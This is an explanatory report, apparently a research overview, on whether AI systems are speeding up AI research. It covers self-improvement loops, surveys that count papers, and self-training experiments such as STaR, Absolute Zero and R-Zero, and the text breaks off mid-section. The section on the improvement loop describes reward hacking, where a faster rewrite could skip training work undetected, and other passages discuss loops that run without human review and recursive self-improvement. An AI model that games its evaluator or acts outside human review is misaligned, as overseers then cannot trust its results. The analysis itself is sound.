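# Evidence that AI systems are improving AI research: what the self-improvement papers show

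## What it means for AI to improve AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems. Since about 2024, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over growing parts of that work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. People call much of this "self-improvement", a word that covers both a chatbot correcting its own draft and a hypothetical machine designing its successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) object that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions.

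As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite serves its stated goal. Such proofs are rarely available for real software, so today's self-rewriting systems mostly use test scores instead.

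### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function whose weights, the numbers set during training, determine what text it produces for a given input. In pre-training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and code. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

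Much of the labour goes into deciding what should go into that training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the process. Researchers think of an improvement, write evaluations to measure its effect, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then merge what works into one of the company's core models. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

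A finer breakdown comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs as lists of tasks, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help here. One task in it reads "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training data held more worked solutions. The idea would pass through the phases roughly like this:

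1. Decide. Someone chooses which experiment to run next, and so whether this idea deserves computing time ahead of its rivals.
2. Design. The researcher turns the hunch into a specification: how many worked solutions to add, at what stage of training, and which comparison would reveal a benefit.
3. Build. An engineer writes the experiment code and assembles the dataset.
4. Run. Someone watches the training run while it is in progress, catches faults and brings the run back to a healthy course. Keeping the hardware working belongs here too.
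5. Analyse. The team studies what came back. If the model scored poorly on a benchmark (a standard test), they work out why.
6. Communicate. The researcher writes a memo with the main findings, so that others can act on them.

Real projects repeat this sequence many times. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and the researchers described a feedback loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said that hypotheses come quickly and implementing them takes a lot of time, but that both are crucial. So an AI system that takes over implementation can save a researcher many hours and still leave the researcher to come up with the hypotheses.

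Epoch AI compiled the list of sixty-odd tasks as a first attempt, using a literature review and brainstorming, along with subjective ratings of how far AI already does each task. The list also describes how people work. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways very unlike human research, which a list like this would not capture.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the same work differently, into carrying it out, reviewing it and making the decisions. They divide decisions further into direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing which research questions to look into and which experiments to run to answer them. Authorisation means approving steps that would do severe or lasting damage if they turned out wrong, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues point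 out that Epoch AI's list includes research decisions but leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI systems working inside a company.

### The improvement loop

Most systems in this literature repeat some version of the same procedure: propose a change, score the result, and keep the change only if the score went up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small, clean example of AI improving AI research, a test the company runs each time it releases a new Claude model. Claude starts from a working program for training a small AI model and has to cut the program's running time as far as it can without failing any of the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. People fix the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so Claude's whole task is to find speed-ups.

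The evaluator is whatever does the scoring. In the speed test it is a timer plus a set of checks. Elsewhere it may be a trained reward model (a model that predicts how good an answer is), another language model acting as judge, or a person. A few evaluators are verifiers, meaning that their approval guarantees the result meets the stated condition. One example is a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. An ordinary test suite doesn't qualify, because faulty code can pass every test in it.

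In such a loop, "better" means only that the evaluator gave a higher score. If a rewrite in the speed test skipped part of the training and the checks didn't detect it, the timer would record a gain and the loop would keep the change. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A loop that tries a thousand changes and keeps the top scorer will also sometimes keep one that was merely lucky because it suited the particular test questions. Careful experimenters therefore finish with a held-out test, on data or tasks that played no part in choosing the winner. This guards well against luck but less well against reward hacking, since a held-out test with the same flaw will accept the same hack.

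In recent work, the part of the loop that proposes changes is often an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, see the result and act again. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that determines when to stop. For self-improvement, it matters whether a change is made to the harness or to the model's weights. A harness is largely text and code, so a person can read a change to it and undo it, and the agent can make such a change in minutes. Changing the weights takes training, and nobody can learn much about what changed by looking at the new weights.

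### What gets better

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its output, where an evaluator defines "better". They sort the research by what improves.

In the mildest case, a model improves its output during use by writing a draft, criticising it and writing another. Its weights don't change, and the gain is lost when the conversation ends. An agent can also save a successful procedure in its harness and reuse it later, and a few methods briefly adjust the weights to suit the question. Chen and colleagues count all of this as improvement during deployment.

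Training makes the gain last because it changes the model's weights, so every later user gets the improvement. Typically, a model produces many solutions to problems with known answers, a program discards the solutions with wrong final answers, and developers train the model on the rest. This training also builds in any mistakes the filter missed, such as bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

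Other work improves the evaluator. Researchers or AI systems may write a more precise scoring guide for an AI judge, or train a reward model that catches errors the previous one missed. This doesn't directly improve anything else, but the evaluator's strengths and faults affect every loop that uses it.

Finally, an AI system can improve AI research by proposing hypotheses, running experiments or discovering algorithms. The resulting findings may benefit a different system. The large claims about self-improvement depend on this kind of improvement, because a more efficient training method can change what next year's model can do, while a polished draft does not. Evidence of the milder kinds of improvement does not by itself show that AI can improve research.

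### Who checks the result

Systems that improve the same thing can differ widely in loop closure, which is how far a cycle of proposing, testing and adopting improvements runs without human review. At one end, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads each edit an AI assistant suggests before accepting it. In the middle, scoring is automatic and people audit the results. For example, a test suite grades thousands of candidates overnight, and in the morning an engineer looks over the winners and decides whether to use any. At the other end, the system generates, tests and applies its own improvements without human review. Chen and colleagues place most of the work they surveyed in the middle.

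Human supervision is only half of what matters, so an AI system running without it is not necessarily a dangerous or dramatic case. Anthropic's speed test could run all night unsupervised and would still only produce faster training code. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed evaluator. It tends to level off, and outsiders can check it because the same evaluator applies before and after.

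Recursive self-improvement (RSI) also requires each improved version to do the next round of improving. An agent that rewrites its own code, then uses the new code to make the next rewrite, is recursive. The process is bounded if a fixed benchmark determines which rewrites are kept. Chen and colleagues call the process open-ended when the system also modifies the criteria for improvement or the method of improving, with no fixed external standard. A rising score is then hard to interpret, since it could come from better work or more lenient grading.

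Companies define "RSI" differently. Anthropic uses it for the strong form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI has allowed that a weaker form could occur while people remain involved. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim of "progress toward RSI" unless they know which version its staff meant.

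None of these distinctions addresses whether the goal was worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme records what improves and who validates the improvement, but takes the objective as given. Before any loop can start, somebody has to choose a problem and a way to score it, and in the speed test people chose both.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often conflate three claims about AI-driven research: that AI helps with AI research, that this help makes the research go faster, and that the speed-up then sustains itself. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

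The claim that AI helps is the easiest to support because it requires only examples of useful work, such as code that runs or experiments that an agent carried out correctly. Whether research goes faster depends on the rest of the process. If a ten-week project includes five weeks of coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks. The uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with AI than without it, is tenfold for coding but about 1.8-fold for the project. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic's engineers now merge so much more code that human review has already become a bottleneck. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its figures for agent use, code and experiments.

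In *When AI Builds AI*, its report on a July 2025 workshop, CSET (a policy research centre at Georgetown University) defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By that definition, a tool that researchers use all day does not count as automation if it speeds nothing up. Most figures on how much researchers use AI do not distinguish use that speeds up research from use that doesn't.

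A self-sustaining speed-up requires a feedback loop, which Chan and colleagues describe in two steps. AI systems that are good at research act as extra researchers, and this larger effective workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model to help build the next one almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

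Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which counteracts the speed-up from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models takes twice as much research effort as the one before, and that the latest took twelve months. If each new generation also doubles the effective workforce, every generation will take twelve months. If it triples the workforce, the next two will take eight months and then a little over five. If it enlarges the workforce only by half, they will take sixteen months and then about twenty-one. In all three cases research goes faster than the original staff could have managed alone, but only in the case where the workforce triples does each generation take less time than the one before.

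Chan and colleagues list other factors that could slow progress. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers does not by itself increase either. Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Training runs take months however skilled the researchers are, though better methods may shorten them. This kind of feedback also predates AI, since better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues suggest AI may differ because it could do a larger share of the work of making its own replacement.

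Chan and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet high enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Experts at the CSET workshop were divided over how likely such an explosion is. According to the workshop's report, some observers see AI's use in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both groups can accept every example of AI doing useful research, because they disagree about what those examples imply.

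## Counts of self-improvement papers

A survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, published in July 2026, covers 1,250 papers posted since the start of 2024 on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. The number of papers per quarter rose from single digits in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026, and 74% of the papers date from 2026.

That curve depends partly on how the counters searched and on what researchers call their work, and both can change much faster than the research does. The number of papers on self-improvement could therefore double every few months without self-improvement itself speeding up.

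### What the survey found

Chen, Wang and Qu collected 871 papers through seven search threads, then added 379 through targeted searches on subjects that self-improvement papers tend to treat as background, especially methods for evaluating results. They sorted the papers into categories by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, with a single annotator.

| What the papers study | Papers | Share |
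|---|---|---|
| Improvement during deployment | 393 | 31% |
| Improvement through training | 340 | 27% |
| Evaluators | 318 | 25% |
| AI carrying out research | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

The survey's main finding is that nearly all of this work is bounded self-refinement with a fixed evaluator. Only about one paper in nine concerns the research process itself, and even those systems mostly pursue goals that people set. The closest to an exception is a system that ran the post-training of a mid-sized model for weeks without human intervention, though people also set its objective.

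The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that their searches shaped the proportions, most clearly for the evaluator category, which they searched for deliberately. Among the 871 papers from the first round alone, deployment and training are still the largest categories in every quarter, and automated research is a third to half the size of either.

Sorting papers by keyword also introduces errors, and the survey had only one annotator, so there is no second opinion to measure them against. In a later project, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used an AI assistant to label self-improvement papers, then had a person independently label a random sample of 30. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 labels. A third reader, who did not know which labels came from whom, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. So the AI assistant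 got roughly one label in five wrong, even though it worked from the full text. Those labels concerned fine details of experimental design, which are harder to judge than the survey's five broad categories, so the survey's error rate, which nobody has measured, may well be lower.

### Testing the growth figure

"Single digits" is an imprecise starting point, so the doubling time can only be estimated. If the first quarter of 2024 had five papers, the count grew a hundredfold over the next nine quarters. That is between six and seven doublings in 27 months, or one about every four months. The doubling time is a little under five months if the starting count was nine.

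All of AI research was growing over the same period, so these counts can only be judged fairly against the growth of arXiv as a whole and of its AI categories. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) fitted trends to the archive's monthly submissions. Between January 2022 and November 2025, computer science papers grew by 24% a year, the artificial intelligence category by 47%, and the category for language research by 44%. Growth of 47% a year multiplies the number of papers by about 2.4 over nine quarters, which would have turned five papers into twelve.

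Avasthi (2026), in a blog post criticising arXiv's new submission limits, writes that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026. Contaldi's figures for the first nine months of each year imply only a doubling over two years. The two may be counting different things, because Contaldi includes papers that list AI only as a secondary category. But even sixfold growth in two years means doubling about every nine months, less than half the pace of the survey's curve.

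General growth in AI research therefore explains only a small part of the curve, and the way a search tool limits its results could explain much more.

A search for a popular phrase might match 40 papers in the first quarter of 2024, and a search for a rare phrase might match three. If both counts grew by 10% a quarter, about the pace of arXiv's AI category, the searches would match 94 and seven papers in the second quarter of 2026. The total would rise from 43 to 101, doubling about every 22 months.

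Now suppose the search tool returns only the newest 125 papers for each query. The popular query uses up its whole allowance on papers from 2026 and returns nothing from the two years before. The rare query has fewer than 50 matches in all, so it returns every one. Anyone counting the results will find three papers in the first quarter and 101 in the last. That looks like a 34-fold rise with a doubling time of a little over five months, though the literature is exactly the same. (The limit of 125 is only an illustration, chosen because 871 papers from seven threads works out at about 124 each.)

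Whether something like this happened depends on the search limits Chen, Wang and Qu set. Their data statement lists the papers, the category assignments and the scripts that generate the figures and bibliography, but not the scripts that ran the searches, which would contain any such limits.

Two details are consistent with a search that favoured new papers. The survey's growth chart covers the 871 papers from the first round, so the 500 or so papers from a single quarter apparently make up about 57% of them. Steady growth from five papers to 500 would put only about 40% in the final quarter. Of the first 80 works in the survey's reference list, 35 date from June 2026, the last full month before the search ended. Both details could also have other explanations, since the field may really have accelerated in the spring of 2026 and survey writers like to cite recent work.

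The start of the curve also looks too low compared with an earlier record compiled by hand. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, kept a public list of cases in which AI systems helped to improve AI systems or their hardware. By October of that year, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) listed 39 cases, several sent in by colleagues. At least ten dated from the six months to late September, or about five a quarter. According to the page, the list is not exhaustive because nobody involved had been able to review all recent AI papers.

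A few people collecting examples in their spare time found about as many per quarter in 2023 as the survey lists for early 2024, so the real number in early 2024 must have been higher. If it was 50 instead of five, the doubling time in the survey's curve would be about eight months.

Much of this work predates the survey. The 2023 list includes a language model that gives feedback on its own writing, a system that generates data for retraining its next version, and GPT-4 searching for better neural network designs. One entry describes language models helping to automate machine learning experiments, the category that matters most for claims about AI research today.

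### Independent counts

A second count, of a narrower subject, shows slower growth. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues 108 methods by which AI programming agents improve themselves. Two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025, and 75 from 2026, up to partway through the third quarter. The rise from six to 25 implies that the number doubled about every six months, and growth continued at a similar pace in the first half of 2026. The collection is curated, and the paper cautions against using it to draw conclusions about the growth of the whole field.

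Growth this fast is not unusual for a new topic in AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at the main AI conferences. At ACL, the leading conference on language processing, the number of papers about large language models rose from five in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

| What was counted | Change | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement papers (Chen, Wang and Qu) | Single digits to about 500 a quarter, early 2024 to mid-2026 | 4 months |
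| Language-model papers at ACL (*Topical Phase Transitions*) | 5 to 447 a year, 2022 to 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Self-improving coding agents (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*) | 6 to 25 a year, 2024 to 2025 | 6 months |
| arXiv's AI category (Contaldi) | 47% a year, 2022 to 2025 | 22 months |
| arXiv's computer science papers (Contaldi) | 24% a year, 2022 to 2025 | 38 months |

By this comparison, research on self-improvement has grown several times faster than AI research in general, and a doubling time of six months or more is easier to defend than one of four months. Topics that start from almost nothing often grow this fast for a while. Most of the language-model papers at ACL came from researchers already in the field. *Topical Phase Transitions* describes language models displacing older subjects such as machine translation, so some of the growth in those papers came from the same community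 adopting a new tool.

### New names for old methods

A third count shows most clearly how much a label can differ from the work it describes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract, and found 173 up to 17 October 2026. Only 20 appeared before 2026. Another 47 appeared between January and August, about six a month, and 106 in the seven weeks from the start of September.

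The monthly rate rose more than tenfold, more likely because the phrase caught on than because AI systems suddenly became more capable. AI tools that shorten the time it takes to finish a paper may also have contributed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also checked 20 established works on self-improvement that an earlier survey had picked as representative, and their search had found only two of them. The other 18 include well-known methods for training a model on its own output, which their creators described in other words.

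A count of papers that use a particular phrase can miss older work that used different terms, which makes the early years look less active than they were. It can also include new work that applies a fashionable term to a familiar method.

The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu uses broader searches but has some of the same problems. One of its threads contains 87 papers on test-time training, in which a model temporarily adjusts its weights to suit the question. The survey notes that most use an older name, test-time adaptation, for the technique, which researchers are now rediscovering for language models. Whether these papers belong in a count of self-improvement research is a matter of judgment, and they outnumber those in the survey's category for theory and safety.

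### Papers that AI helped to write

AI also affects the count by making papers quicker to produce. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and names AI tools as one cause. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

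Contaldi's own paper shows how quickly some studies can now be done. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interventions from Contaldi, who estimates that the same work would normally have taken at least a week.

The recent surge in paper submissions hardly shows in AI research. Contaldi found that submissions outside computer science began growing faster in early 2026, soon after companies released models able to work on their own for long stretches. Mathematics changed most, rising from 3,945 submissions in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. From December 2025 onwards, submissions were about 5% below their earlier trend in the AI category and 21% below in the language category. Those trends were already steep, so the shortfall is compatible with a good deal of AI-written work. But there is no sign of a sudden increase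 in 2026 that would explain the survey's curve.

Estimates of how much text comes from AI also suggest that AI writing tools can't account for much of the hundredfold rise. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied two detection methods to computer science papers on arXiv. For papers other than reviews, the estimated AI-generated share rose from 6% in 2023 to 19% in 2025 by one method, and from 3% to 23% by the other. Detectors make mistakes, and a researcher may have AI write up an experiment that would have happened anyway. But even if half of the survey's papers from the second quarter of 2026 existed only because AI wrote them, which is a generous upper limit, removing them would take away one doubling out of nearly seven and lengthen the doubling time from four months to just under five.

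### Work that never reaches arXiv

Companies that build frontier models have the most computing power for this kind of research and strong commercial reasons to keep the results private. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their sample misses such work. An arXiv search would also miss results that companies disclose elsewhere, such as Anthropic's test of how far Claude can speed up training code, which the company described in an essay on its website.

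The missing papers are not a random sample, so the count is biased as well as too low. Anyone with a modest budget can study how a chatbot revises its answers, and most who do will want to publish. Very few organisations can test whether an AI system improves the training of a frontier model, and if one of them found a method that worked extremely well, it might have less reason to publish than if the method had failed. This may partly explain why the automated research category is smaller.

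The archive's rules exclude other papers. The Decoder reported that arXiv now accepts computer science reviews and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. Arguments about the theory, safety and governance of self-improvement often take the form of position papers, so the rule probably shrinks the survey's smallest category. Counts from before and after the change also aren't fully comparable.

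### Why some topics are crowded

Chen, Wang and Qu offer four explanations for the uneven sizes of their categories, which they present as hypotheses for others to test.

The first is how easily results can be checked. Code comes with tests and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, so a researcher in either area learns within minutes whether a change helped. Experiments are therefore quick and give clear results to publish. Judging whether an AI system has chosen an interesting hypothesis takes far longer, and experts may disagree.

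Cost also affects how many papers each category has. To study how a model revises its drafts, a researcher only has to pay for access to the model. Studying training requires specialised chips. Automated research requires a good deal of software around the model, long runs and, for the most ambitious results, the computing power of a large company. The number of papers in the three categories falls in the same order, from 393 to 340 to 139. Similarly, only 14 of the 108 methods in the catalogue of coding agents mainly update the model itself, while the rest change other parts of the agent.

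The third explanation is herding. Once a recipe is easy to follow and easy to score, many groups try variations at the same time. One example is on-policy self-distillation, in which a student copy of a model learns to match the predictions of a teacher copy that is also given extra information, such as a worked solution. This was not a separate line of research eighteen months before the survey, but by July 2026 there were 56 papers on it.

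The last explanation is what research institutions reward. Until recently, researchers treated evaluation as a chore in papers about other topics, and few built a career on it. Theory and governance work doesn't raise a benchmark score or help ship a product, so it attracts fewer people than the stakes might suggest.

The first two explanations are difficult to separate because programming tasks are both easy to check and cheap to run. Training methods would make a better test, because it is easy to measure whether a new method produces a better model, but each attempt can be expensive. If easy checking attracts researchers, many should be working on training methods despite the expense. The 340 papers on training offer some support for this, though many of them use small models that cost little to train.

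All four explanations are about attention and convenience, and a count of papers is reasonably good evidence for those. It shows that many more people now work on self-improvement and that they gather where experiments are quick and affordable. It doesn't measure capability, because a paper adds one to the total whether or not its method works. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read beyond the abstracts to find out what papers labeled as self-improvement had done. Of their 173 papers, 114 built a system meant to improve itself and tested the result. Only 26 claimed that the process of making improvements had itself become better, which is what would set recursive self-improvement apart from ordinary tuning. Four of those 26 checked the claim directly, by running the earlier and later versions of the process from the same starting point, with the same budget, and comparing what they produced.

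## Experiments in which models correct or train themselves

A model can improve its own work by revising an answer during use or by training on material it produced. The most important difference between these experiments is the source of feedback. Some check results against something outside the model, such as a known answer or a running program, while others rely on the model's own evaluations.

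### Revising an answer

Criticising and rewriting a draft helps only if the model can recognise its own mistakes.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their own reasoning. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 95.5% of 200 school maths problems right at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When GPT-3.5 revised an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

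Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. It could not have fallen, because the model revised only wrong answers. Another reported gain came from having copies of a model debate each problem. Two rounds of debate among three copies used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0%, while taking the most common answer from nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

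Those models are now three years old. According to Chen and colleagues, later work found that unaided review helps somewhat with explicit requirements that a model can check, and some researchers now train models to revise by rewarding corrections that reach the right answer. Most new systems give the reviewer outside information, such as the error message from a failed program. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds without such information. The amount of change per round fell by 55% as they settled into rewording what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round restored progress.

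### Training on its own answers

STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write worked solutions to questions, trains it on the ones that reach the known answer, and repeats the process in rounds. After each round, the model can solve some questions it previously got wrong, and these solutions become new training examples for the next round. People no longer have to write the solutions, but they still supply the questions and the correct answers.

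Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) describes a method that trains a model without an answer key. The model writes several responses to a request, grades them, and is then trained to prefer those it graded highly. Since one model does both jobs, its grading can improve along with its writing. Its mistakes can also carry over, because a model that writes a false claim will probably accept that claim when grading.

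For questions with short answers, a model can mark its own work more simply by attempting the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct.

### How a loop reinforces its own mistake

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price, which is $100. The model answers correctly in 40% of its attempts. In the other 60%, it adds 20% to the sale price and answers $96. The majority vote picks $96, so training rewards every attempt that made the mistake.

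He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how far one round of such training can move a model. If a share p of attempts gives the majority answer, the new share is at most

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is a number above 1 that depends on how tightly the training method holds the model to its previous behaviour. Put more simply, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. With k = 2, the odds of answering $96 go from 3:2 to 3:1, then 6:1, and so on.

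| Round | Attempts that match the majority vote | Attempts that are correct | Correct attempts if training used the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 73% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 91% |

The loop's own score rises from 60% to 96% while accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. If the model had started out right 60% of the time, the same arithmetic would have raised its accuracy to 96%, because majority voting amplifies whichever answer the model already tends to give. Real training moves in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

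He and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small model on single maths problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model switched answers, twice to the right one and once to a wrong one.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, training by majority vote at first did as well as training on the true answers, presumably because the model's most common answer was right often enough. Then accuracy fell while the model's answers continued to agree more with each other. He et al. tried five rewards based on the model's votes or confidence and tuned each one, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 training steps. One reward multiplied together the probabilities of all the words in a response, which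 favours short responses, so the model learned to be too brief. Two others led it to pad its answers with repetition.

Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse. The model even improved on separate tests after training on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. He et al. suspect that such a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. The method is therefore usable for adapting a model to a few problems at hand, but a poor candidate for large-scale training.

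### Models that set their own problems

In 2025 researchers began removing the questions as well. They call this training from "zero data", meaning nobody supplies problems or solutions at this stage, though the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing in pre-training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model set programming problems and solve them, while the programming language Python did the checking:

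1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise the output becomes part of the answer key.
3. The model tries to fill in a missing piece. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the attempt, and correct answers earn a reward.
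5. The model also earns a reward for setting the problem. The reward is larger the less often the model solves it, but drops to zero if the model never succeeds.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, and the cycle starts again.

Zhao and colleagues started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion weights then improved its average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although every practice problem had been a program. Some of these tests are small, however, and on one maths competition a rise from 6.7% to 20% means solving six problems out of 30 instead of two. A weaker starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained less, rising from 16.0 to 19.2, and it reached 20.5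 when trained on human-made maths problems instead.

Python can check programs but not ordinary maths questions written in English, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a majority vote. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and a second copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the answers agree, on the theory that such questions are at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, treating the most common answer as correct.

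A 4-billion-weight model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and reached 49.1 in the third, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner. Practising on questions from an untrained Challenger was enough to raise the average to 45.0, so some of the gain didn't depend on the Challenger learning anything.

The answer key became less accurate as the questions got harder. Google's Gemini judged 71% of the majority answers correct in the first round and 42% in the fourth. Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong answers fully explain the decline in the models' performance, because the smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its key was right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving when 49% of its key was right. When they used a single model for both roles, it peaked after one round and its answer key was less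 accurate from the start, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Researchers have since extended the approach to new kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) to reasoning over long texts. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, in which the model writes code that draws pictures, so it can practise on questions about images. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver.

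### Model collapse

Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that part of R-Zero's decline may be a form of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually degenerate.

A simple calculation shows why rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 100 mentions a certain rare disease, and each generation of a model learns from 100 documents written by the one before. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. If that happens, the next generation never learns of the disease and can't write about it, so it is lost for good. A topic that appears in half of the documents has almost no chance of being lost this way.

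The usual reply is that developers can keep mixing in real data. If every generation also trains on the original documents, the disease reappears in the training data each time. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work that fits both positions: models degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, and real data is one of several things that can maintain variety. They conclude that loops degrade when cut off from all outside information, but that no practical system has to be cut off. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

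A program that rejects wrong solutions keeps errors out of the training data, but it can't restore a topic that the model has stopped writing about.

### Does a better evaluator bring more improvement?

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from the most to the least reliable. The reliable ones tend to work on fewer kinds of task.

| Evaluator | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts only valid proofs | Needs the problem in a formal language |
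| Tests and running code | Shows what a program really does | Faulty code can pass every test |
| Reward model or AI judge | Can grade essays and other open-ended work | Has errors that training can exploit |
| The model's own confidence or majority vote | Cheap, and needs no answer key | Counts confident mistakes as successes |

They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Comparisons between papers are weak evidence for it, since a system that proves theorems differs from a chatbot in many ways besides its evaluator. Experiments that change only the evaluator are more informative.

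Some of these experiments support the claim. GPT-4's revisions improved its results when guided by the correct answers, but worsened them when it had to revise without that help. He and colleagues found that a model kept its gains when trained on true answers, but its performance eventually collapsed when it was trained on the majority vote among its own answers. They also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Models that checked whether their solutions hit the target learned far more than models rewarded for confidence. Both kinds of model were grading their own work, but checking a sum is much easier than finding one. A model's evaluation of its own work can therefore be fairly good or very bad, depending on the task.

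However, when Huang, Yu and colleagues compared their method, R-Zero, with Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero scored about 3.5 points higher in maths despite its much less reliable answer key. R-Zero trained on maths questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so relevant training may have mattered more than accurate marking.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The evaluator in this kind of loop decides which of the model's problems are fit for training and which answers earn a reward. Pu and colleagues varied these two decisions separately, using a model that writes its own Python programs and predicts their output. The model was initially about 14% accurate.

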